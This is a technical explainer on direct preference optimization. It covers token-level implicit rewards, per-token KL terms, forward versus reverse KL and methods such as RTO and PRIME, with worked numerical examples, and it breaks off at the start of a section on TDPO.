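# Token-level KL control and per-token weighting in direct preference optimization

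## Preference pairs, the reference model and the sum over tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to the human judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it. DPO replaces both steps with one classification loss. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, and a coefficient, β, sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy.

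β applies to whole answers. A language model, however, produces an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and a single token can decide whether the answer is right. Since 2024 several groups have tried to move the control that β exerts down to individual tokens. Their methods all modify the same short derivation.

### The pair, the objective and the loss

Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common test bed, holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. The policy, π, is the model being trained, while the reference model, π_ref, stays frozen. Both usually start as the same network, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

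RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r is the reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

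This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one response earns a reward 1 higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) at β = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

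Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

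$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In this form β converts log-ratios into rewards instead of multiplying a penalty, so it constrains the policy only indirectly. Suppose judges prefer y_w nine times in ten. To match that rate, the difference inside σ must be log 9, about 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 2.2 at β = 1 and by 22 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy move much further from the reference model to fit the same preference.

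Because the loss compares ratios, it can fall while the policy still gives the worse answer the higher probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on held-out pairs in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. At β = 0.1, the reward implied by the ratio ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, against 49.5% for the policy's own probabilities. At β = 0.005, the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%.

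Lowering β helps only up to a point. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, the Mistral model's score rose from 7.57 before DPO to 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, peaked at a higher β, scoring 10.46 at β = 0.02. It fell below its pre-DPO score of 8.50 at β = 0.01 and degenerated at β = 0.005. These 2024 results, from models of about 7 billion parameters, show that β is hard to choose because the best value is close to the point of collapse, and that point differs between models.

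### One sum, with every token at weight 1

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t.$$

Write y^t for the token at position t and y^(<t) for everything before it. The token log-ratio, ℓ_t, is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the policy gives y^t after x and y^(<t), divided by the probability that the reference model gives it there. β times this log-ratio is the implicit token reward. Standard DPO sums these terms, giving every token a weight of 1.

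A small invented pair shows the consequence. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "Canberra is the capital." and the rejected one is "Sydney is the capital.", and each word and the full stop count as one token. Partway through training the probabilities might look like this:

| Chosen token | Reference → policy | Log-ratio | Rejected token | Reference → policy | Log-ratio |
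|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 → 0.60 | +0.405 | Sydney | 0.30 → 0.15 | −0.693 |
| is | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.000 | is | 0.90 → 0.81 | −0.105 |
| the | 0.80 → 0.84 | +0.049 | the | 0.80 → 0.72 | −0.105 |
| capital | 0.50 → 0.55 | +0.095 | capital | 0.50 → 0.40 | −0.223 |
| . | 0.60 → 0.54 | −0.105 | . | 0.60 → 0.66 | +0.095 |
| Sum | | +0.444 | Sum | | −1.032 |

The sums differ by 1.476. With β = 0.1, the input to σ is 0.148, its output is 0.537, and the loss is −log 0.537 = 0.622. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693.

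The gradient of the loss, which determines the next update, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr),$$

where m is the number inside σ, here 0.148. The factor β σ(−m) comes to 0.046. It shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But it is one factor for the whole pair. All five chosen tokens get an upward push of 0.046 on their log-probabilities and all five rejected tokens a downward push of the same size. "Sydney" is the only mistake in the rejected response, yet the loss pushes just as hard against "is", "the", "capital" and the full stop that follow it. (Equal pushes need not produce equal changes. A token that already has probability 0.9 has less room to rise than one at 0.4, and the tokens share the network's parameters.)

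### What the loss leaves out

The derivation starts from a KL penalty, but the resulting loss contains no KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. This is accurate at the exact optimum: a policy that reproduced the preference probabilities for every possible pair of responses would be π*, which optimally balances reward against KL under the original objective. But a training set supplies perhaps two responses per prompt. The loss then depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in those two responses, and only through the difference between their summed log-ratios. If both sums fell by 5, the loss would not change.

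In the code for *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the plain DPO loss uses only one number per position from each model, the log-probability of the token in the data. Computing a KL divergence instead requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at that position.

Take one position with a vocabulary of three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the policy gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). There are two ways to measure the divergence, depending on which model supplies the average. Forward KL averages over the reference model:

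$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}=0.092.$$

Reverse KL, the direction in the RLHF objective, averages over the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}=0.085.$$

If the data contain the first token here, DPO uses only that token's log-ratio, log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336. If the policy changes to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), the third token's probability is close to zero. The first token's log-ratio stays the same, and so does its contribution to the loss, but forward KL rises from 0.092 to 0.892 and reverse KL from 0.085 to 0.229.

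Zeng and colleagues define the sequential KL of a response as the sum, over its positions, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Five positions like the first one above would give a sequential forward KL of 0.46. When the response is sampled from the model whose probabilities weight the average in the KL, the expected value of this sum equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues rely on this equality when they report a sequence-level KL as a sum over time steps. The equality also means that the penalty in the original objective was already a sum over positions, with the same β at each. It does not hold along a chosen or rejected response from a dataset, where the sequential KL measures only how much the models' next-token distributions differ along that particular text.

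When Liu and colleagues compared token log-probabilities before and after DPO, they found that a small set of tokens had shifted much further than the rest, and that lowering β enlarged the set. A log-ratio of −10 between the two models means that a token has become about 22,000 times less likely. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-response token fell most in probability, which fits their observation that models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. They conclude that the sequence-level constraint does not effectively prevent extreme shifts on single tokens.

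### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

The two directions of KL differ most where one model gives a token almost no probability. As the policy's probability for a token that the reference model uses goes to zero, forward KL grows without limit, because log(π_ref/π) goes to infinity while its coefficient, π_ref, stays fixed. A policy that minimizes forward KL therefore gives some probability to every token the reference model uses, which researchers call mass-covering or mode-covering behavior (a mode is a peak of the distribution). In reverse KL the coefficient is π, so a token to which the policy gives zero probability contributes zero. A policy that minimizes reverse KL can therefore concentrate on one peak and give little probability to the others, which is called mode-seeking behavior.

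*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, overstates the contrast when it says that under reverse KL the policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". Moving all the probability in the example onto the first token, (1, 0, 0), makes forward KL infinite, but it also raises reverse KL to log 2 = 0.693, because the first token gains the probability that the others lose. *TMPO* also derives a diversity guarantee from Pinsker's inequality, by which a forward KL below δ keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of its target. The inequality holds for reverse KL too. Unlike reverse KL, forward KL also protects rare options, whose disappearance hardly changes any absolute probability.

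*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows, for simple categorical distributions, that minimizing reverse KL can be mode-seeking even when the model could represent the target perfectly, shifting probability onto a subset of the likely options within a few gradient steps. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that mode-seeking objectives often perform better and proposes a regularizer that strengthens mode-seeking.

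Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the trade-off directly in *Beyond Reverse KL* by deriving DPO-style losses for other divergences. Under forward KL, the loss uses −1/u in place of log u, where u is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Because u is a product over tokens, −1/u does not split into a sum over tokens as log u does, so the token-by-token reading above applies only to reverse KL.

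### How papers measure diversity

Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Anthropic dataset and drew 25 responses per prompt by nucleus sampling, which samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold, here 0.95. The results are from 2023, and they remain the usual starting point:

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
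|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (standard DPO) | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL increased diversity but lowered accuracy by 13 points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise, gave almost the same results as reverse KL. All of the accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests an evaluation on 256 examples and a standard error of about three points, so the gap between the first two rows is within noise.

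Predictive entropy, −Σ p log p, is higher when a model's distribution spreads probability more evenly. In the three-token example, it falls from 1.03 for the reference model to 0.80 for the policy. Self-BLEU and distinct-n instead measure diversity across a pool of sampled texts. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines self-BLEU as the average overlap in short word sequences between each sample and the others, so lower values mean more diversity. It defines distinct-n as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, so higher values mean more diversity.

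The two kinds of measure can disagree. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes a model that splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms with nearly identical continuations. Its distribution has two real branches, but its sampled texts overlap heavily, so self-BLEU is high. The same paper finds only a weak correlation between the two kinds of measure in its data. Entropy is also a poor indicator of quality. In a self-training experiment in *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), the model became far more confident but far worse at predicting what people write. Over nine generations, its predictive perplexity (entropy in exponential form) fell from 26.3 to 2.4, while the perplexity of human-written reference text under the model rose from 50.3 to 2,189.

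Entropy and Self-BLEU values are safe to compare only within one table. For standard DPO, Wang and colleagues report an entropy of 12.25, while Zeng and colleagues report 3.196, also for Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic data with 25 nucleus samples at 0.95. Self-BLEU depends on the length of the word sequences it counts, and *Richness Is Not Evenness* uses sequences of up to two words in one experiment and up to four in another.

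### Where finer control can enter

Training on the Canberra pair can be refined in three ways. The first is to add a KL term at each position, which brings the rest of the vocabulary into the loss, so that the loss can distinguish a policy that deletes a token from one that keeps it. The second is to weight the tokens. Multiplying the log-ratio of "Sydney" by 3 and that of the full stop by 0 makes the loss push down mostly on the error. But the pair doesn't show which token should get the 3, so any weighting scheme has to estimate it. The third is to add a label that supplies this information directly. An annotator who crosses out "Sydney" and writes "Canberra" has marked the wrong token as well as the worse answer.

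## The reward that direct preference optimization implies for each token

In the Canberra example, training gave "Sydney" a token log-ratio of −0.693. At β = 0.1, its implicit token reward is −0.069, the lowest of the ten tokens. Calling this number a reward needs justification, because the original DPO derivation has a single reward for the whole response, which the chain rule later splits into a sum over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) provided that justification in *From r to Q* by deriving the same loss from a setting in which every token earns its own reward.

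### A decision at every token

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of states and actions, where each action leads to the next state. The original derivation has one state, the prompt, and one action, the entire response. In *From r to Q*, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the transition is deterministic. The episode ends at the end-of-response token. Each token has reward r(s_t, y^t), and the Bradley–Terry model compares the sums of token rewards for the two responses.

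The policy then has to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t\Bigl[r(s_t,y^t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}\Bigr].$$

Two quantities solve this problem. The value V*(s) is the most that the policy can expect to collect from state s onward, counting rewards and subtracting KL penalties; it is zero once the response has ended. The Q-function Q*(s, a) is the reward for token a plus the value of the state that a leads to. (The paper also puts β log π_ref inside Q*, which changes the notation only.) At each position the choice of a token has the same form as the whole-response problem in the previous section, and so does its solution:

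$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the implicit token reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y^t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

When these terms are summed along a response, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the sum of the token rewards minus V*(s_1), the value of the bare prompt. V*(s_1) equals β log Z(x) and, as before, cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The result is the ordinary DPO loss.

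The equation shows how a judgment of a finished answer can become a reward for each token. If the judgment depends only on the complete text, r is zero until the last token. Every earlier token then has an implied reward of V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t), which is how much that token raised or lowered the response's prospects. "Sydney" gets a low implied reward as soon as it appears, because few good answers can still follow.

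Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the optimal advantage. An advantage usually compares a token with the average token under a policy, so it averages zero under that policy. The implied reward instead equals the usual advantage under π* plus β times the reverse KL at that position, so its average under π* is positive wherever π* differs from the reference model.

They also prove that the log-ratio form can reproduce the preferences generated by any token reward function. The converse, that any policy is optimal for some reward, matters more for a partly trained model. One such reward is the policy's own β log(π/π_ref), under which V* is zero at every state. The log-ratios computed from a checkpoint therefore give a reward that the checkpoint already maximizes. Whether a human judge would assign the same reward depends on how well training fitted the preferences.

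The result holds only if both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. If a length limit cuts a response off, the value of the unfinished text remains uncancelled in that response's sum. The paper's algebra also has two errors. It misplaces β and the partition function where it restates DPO, and it has the wrong sign on V*(s_1) in a later formula. Neither affects the result, since both concern terms that are the same for every response to a prompt.

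Under the Q-function reading, log π* already contains the future value of each token, so searching for the most probable continuation under a DPO policy should amount to searching for the highest KL-penalized reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several probable partial responses at each step instead of one. They trained Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries at three values of β, and asked GPT-4 to compare the output with the preferred human-rated summary on 256 held-out posts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect reward. They tested only DPO models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from searching a learned reward and how much beam search might bring to any language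 model.

### Why preferences cannot fix the split

The extra terms V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t) are a case of potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward for each step, where Φ can be any function of the state. Rafailov and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with proving that this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In text generation, it also leaves every preference between whole responses unchanged, provided Φ is zero at the end of each response.

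An invented example with two-token answers shows how much freedom this leaves. The prompt asks for the capital of New Mexico, and the possible answers are "Santa Fe", "Santa Rosa" and "Los Alamos". The judge gives the correct answer, "Santa Fe", a reward of 2 and the others 0, and β is 1. The reference model starts with "Santa" or "Los" with probability 0.5 each, follows "Santa" with "Fe" or "Rosa" with probability 0.5 each, and always follows "Los" with "Alamos".

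| Token | Reward on the last token | Shaped, with Φ = 2 after "Santa" | DPO's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Fe | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Rosa | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| Los | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Alamos | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total, Santa Fe | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Total, Santa Rosa | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Total, Los Alamos | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

In every column, the total reward for "Santa Fe" is 2 higher than for each of the other answers, so a Bradley–Terry judge prefers it 88% of the time. But the first column gives "Fe" a positive reward and "Rosa" zero, while the second gives "Fe" zero and "Rosa" a negative reward. More comparisons of complete answers could not distinguish the two columns. The DPO column belongs to the same family, with V* as the potential. Its totals are all lower by V*(s_1) = 0.95, which affects no comparison.

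DPO's column also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had followed "Santa" with "Fe" nine times in ten, the judge's preferences would be the same, but the implied reward would drop from 0.57 to 0.09 for "Fe" and to −1.91 for "Rosa". A token that settles the answer can have an implied reward close to zero because the reference model already gave it a high probability, so a small log-ratio does not prove that a token was unimportant.

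Even if everyone agreed on a convention, preferences could still leave token rewards undetermined for a second reason. With complete preference data, DPO's column is unique, because the totals determine π* and π* determines every log-ratio. Real training data contain only a pair or so per prompt, and the Canberra loss would be the same if the rejected response's whole −1.032 sat on the full stop. Where the shift falls depends on the network and the rest of the dataset. A word like "is" appears in both chosen and rejected responses, so its upward and downward pushes roughly cancel over many pairs, while a word that appears mainly in bad answers is pushed mostly downward. This is probably how credit assignment, the sorting of tokens into helpful and harmful, could emerge from labels on whole responses.

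Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, accept that the split is a convention. They use the log-ratio because it is reproducible for a given policy and reference model, and do not claim that their method would still work with a different split. The choice of split matters to any method that treats tokens unequally. Doubling the weight of the second token in the table makes "Santa Fe" beat "Los Alamos" by 4 in the first column, by 2 in the second and by about 2.6 in the third, although all three columns began with identical preferences.

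### Where the implied reward falls

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment by planting errors in summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and been offered 38,000. The correct summary reported the offer and called the job entry-level. The researchers made a copy that changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then coloured each token by its implicit reward under the 2.8-billion-parameter model. "250k" and "management" stood out, while the surrounding tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. The second error stood out even with the first already in the context. Two other posts gave similar results, with "busted knee" planted in a summary about shin splints and "iPhone" in one about a video camera.

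The evidence is three edited summaries, scored by eye. The paper calls it qualitative and asks for a larger study. The edits are also unusually easy to locate, because each one contradicts the post in only a word or two. When an answer is worse because it is vague or leaves something out, no particular token contains the error.

For tokens drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward at any position is −β times the forward KL between the two models, so it is never positive. In the three-token example from the previous section, the average log-ratio is −0.092 over the reference model's tokens and +0.085 over the policy's own. Text that resembles the reference model's output will therefore have mildly negative average rewards throughout, even when nothing is wrong with it. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in training. When they fine-tuned on the chosen summaries first and used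 the result as the reference model, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them widened. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

Besides the extreme shifts on a few tokens, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline in line with the argument above: most tokens lost probability under their Mistral models on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. That dataset has about 64,000 instruction pairs with GPT-4 scores.

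The reward these extreme log-ratios imply depends on β. At β = 0.01, a log-ratio of −10 is a reward of only −0.1, even though the model is about 22,000 times less likely to sample the token than the reference model is. When β is small, extreme shifts in probability thus express ordinary preferences.

The end-of-response token fell furthest among the frequent tokens. Nothing follows it, so its implied reward is its own reward minus the value of the text so far. This implied reward is low wherever the trained policy favors continuing, which is consistent with the rise in average answer length from 205 for the starting model to 359 for the best DPO model. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant whose reward was the policy's log-probability alone, with no division by the reference model. At its best setting, it wrote answers of average length 745 and scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25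 for DPO. Its probability of stopping also separated chosen from rejected responses less clearly, which suggests that the reference model restrains decisions about length even at a small β.

Less reassuring evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They coloured a chosen and a rejected solution to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, by standardized implicit reward. The large rewards fell on line breaks, in the correct solution and the incorrect one alike. The model overlooked the amounts of money that decided whether the answer was right, "$7", "$133" and "$135". (Zhao and colleagues cite this result as covering punctuation as well as line breaks.)

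Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a policy that generates text must give high probability to likely tokens, whether or not those tokens are correct, so a confident mistake can receive a high reward. Second, the reward divides by the reference model's probability, so an odd value of that probability produces an outlier. To fix this, they train a separate scoring model that does not generate text.

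The form of the loss suggests another reason for the noise. If line breaks earn the same inflated reward in both responses and occur equally often, they add the same amount to both sums, so the loss does not change and gives no pressure to remove the inflation. In the arithmetic example, the reference model's confidence could also play a part, as it did with "Fe". Once the preceding text has set up a sum, the next figure may be nearly certain under both models, and its log-ratio will be close to zero whether or not the figure matters. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the noise to early training, after finding that the ranking of tokens by implicit reward keeps changing until late in the run. One coloured problem and three edited summaries are not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

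### Feeding the rewards back into reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, estimates at each step how much better the sampled token was than expected. But the usual reward model scores only the finished response. Common implementations attach this score to the last token and give every other token only its KL penalty, so PPO has to learn from many samples which tokens contributed to the score.

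Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, filled in the missing rewards with DPO's log-ratios. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model on preference pairs and freezes it. Then it restarts from the reference model and runs PPO. At each iteration the current policy π writes a response, and each token receives

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}.$$

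The last token also receives β₃ times the score of an ordinary reward model, to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short. The authors set β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.01 and β₃ = 1.

The ratio of the first two coefficients determines the policy that PPO optimizes toward. Without the reward model, the policy that maximizes the expression above is proportional to π_ref (π_dpo/π_ref)^(β₁/β₂). With equal coefficients, this optimum is the DPO model itself, and PPO would add nothing. With β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.01, the exponent is 5, so where DPO doubled the odds of one response against another relative to the reference model, the optimum multiplies them by 32. (The implementation also normalizes rewards, so the effective exponent may differ.) RTO's token reward therefore amplifies the preferences DPO learned, and the reward model's score at the end of the response corrects the total.

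In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Zhong and colleagues compared RTO with several baselines by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, RTO won 27.0% of comparisons, SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) 25.5%, PPO 19.5% and plain DPO 17.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user questions that a language model also grades, the style-corrected scores were 20.3 for RTO, 16.2 for PPO, 14.5 for SimPO and 13.2 for DPO. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so the standard error of a 27% win rate is about 1.6 points. RTO's 1.5-point lead over SimPO on that benchmark is therefore within noise, while its lead on Arena-Hard is 5.8 points.

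The ablations say more about token rewards than the headline scores. The authors moved the same rewards to different places:

| Variant | Where the reward lands | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | The end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| Delayed | The last token only | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | Every token, with DPO's total subtracted at the last token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

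Denser rewards did better, and the drop from rewarding every token to rewarding only the last is much larger than the noise. RS-PPO subtracts the DPO total at the last token, so the total reward of a complete response depends only on the ordinary reward model. This is exact potential-based shaping, where Φ is the running sum of DPO's rewards over the text so far. By the theorem, RS-PPO has the same optimal policy as PPO with the ordinary reward model alone. In practice, it scored as well as RTO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lower on Arena-Hard.

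Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO reward works mainly as shaping, giving PPO an early signal of which tokens look promising, and that its exact total hardly matters. The convention doesn't change the optimum here, though it still affects how quickly training gets there. The learning curves fit this explanation, since RTO matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 score with about an eighth of the data and kept improving as PPO levelled off. The plain PPO baseline is an imperfect control, however, because it used a reward model of 8 billion parameters where RTO and RS-PPO used one of 1 billion.

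The paper supports the efficiency claim with a counting argument. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner who sees only a score for each complete response may have to try all A^H responses. Suppose instead that the reward for each token is the log of a strong model's probability for it, and that the best response has probability at least A^(−ξ). Once a partial response's probability falls below that threshold, the learner can rule out every response that begins with it, so A^(ξ+1) samples are enough. With A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, the count falls from 8 to 4. But the saving depends on how the reward is split across tokens. If the whole log-probability is placed on the last token, each response has the same total reward, but the learner can't rule anything out from a partial response. The argument shows that a good split helps, but leaves open whether DPO's log-ratios,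 which are learned from whole-response labels, are a good split.

An earlier summarization test also favored RTO, though its estimates were less precise. GPT-4 chose RTO's summaries over PPO's in 67 of 100 cases and over DPO's in 61, each with a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the final answer but not the reasoning. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps, but training one usually requires people to label each step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) instead trained language models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only an outcome label for each solution, and computed each step's reward from the log-ratios of the tokens. It tested the resulting reward models on the MATH benchmark with best-of-N sampling, which draws N solutions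 and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

The experiments compared several losses, including DPO and cross-entropy, which classifies each solution separately as right or wrong and so needs no pairs. Cross-entropy worked best when the selection also weighted solutions by their scores, and it needed less data than DPO. Adding labels for individual steps did not improve results further.

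Without pairs, however, V*(s_1) no longer cancels, because the cancellation relied on two responses sharing a prompt. If the summed log-ratio serves as the score, exp(score/β) must average exactly 1 over the reference model's responses, because probabilities add up to one. On an easy problem that the reference model always solves, the scores therefore cannot all be positive, even though every label is "correct". They can still rank solutions to a single problem, which is all that best-of-N requires.

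Two other results from the same paper are reasons not to read too much into the log-ratio. Leaving out the reference model at inference did not hurt accuracy on the models and tasks tested, even though the reward is a ratio in theory. Being a good reward model also did not make a model a good policy, since only the model trained with KTO, another loss for unpaired labels, improved at solving problems itself, and it was the worst reward model of the group.

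PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the calculation. For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses and a checker marks each final answer. The reward model learns only from those marks, and its log-ratios give the token rewards. The advantage used to update the policy is the sum of two terms: the total of the token rewards from a given position to the end, and the response's outcome score minus the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. With four responses marked 1, 0, 0 and 1, the second term is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for the first response and 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 for the second. PRIME does not rescale these numbers by their standard deviation.

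The shaping equation explains why summing log-ratios is sensible. At the optimum, the implied rewards from position t to the end add up to the true rewards still to come minus V*(s_t). The sum therefore already measures the outcome relative to the value of the state, as subtracting a baseline does in reinforcement learning.

Each estimate contains errors, and a sum accumulates them. The survey describes an alternative, PURE, that addresses this problem for process rewards in general. Under PURE, each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps receive 0. For a solution with step rewards 0.3, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, summing forward gives returns of 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, so the policy learns to repeat the opening steps. PURE gives −0.4 to the first three steps and 0 to the last, so a policy can no longer increase its return by adding steps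 that the reward model overrates. However, the minimum depends on the split. The worst token in "Santa Fe" has a reward of 0 in the first two columns of the New Mexico table and 0.48 in the third.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same interpretation to agents that act over many turns. Each step is a whole action, such as a command or a query, and its reward is β times the log-ratio of that action's probability. The reference is the policy from the previous update rather than a frozen starting model, so the reward reflects what was learned from the latest round of outcomes. According to the paper, PRIME handles only tasks with a binary outcome.

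Agents strain the derivation at the point where text generation made it easy. Appending a token always leads to the same next state, but a search engine or another player can respond in different ways to the same action. Zhong and colleagues work out the extra term. With random transitions the log-ratios add up to

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_1)+\sum_t\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s_{t+1})\bigr),$$

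where s' is the next state before chance has settled it. The last sum measures luck. It is zero when the environment is deterministic and negative when events turned out better than the agent could have expected. A loss that treats the log-ratios as the full reward will give an agent's actions credit for a fortunate search result.

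## How a per-token KL term enters the loss

Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO), introduced by Zeng and colleagues, adds a KL divergence at each position to DPO's implicit token rewards. The extra term comes from a derivation very similar to the one in the previous section, except that TDPO values a partial response by how well the reference model would complete it on average, whereas DPO uses how well the best policy could complete it.

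### An objective for each position

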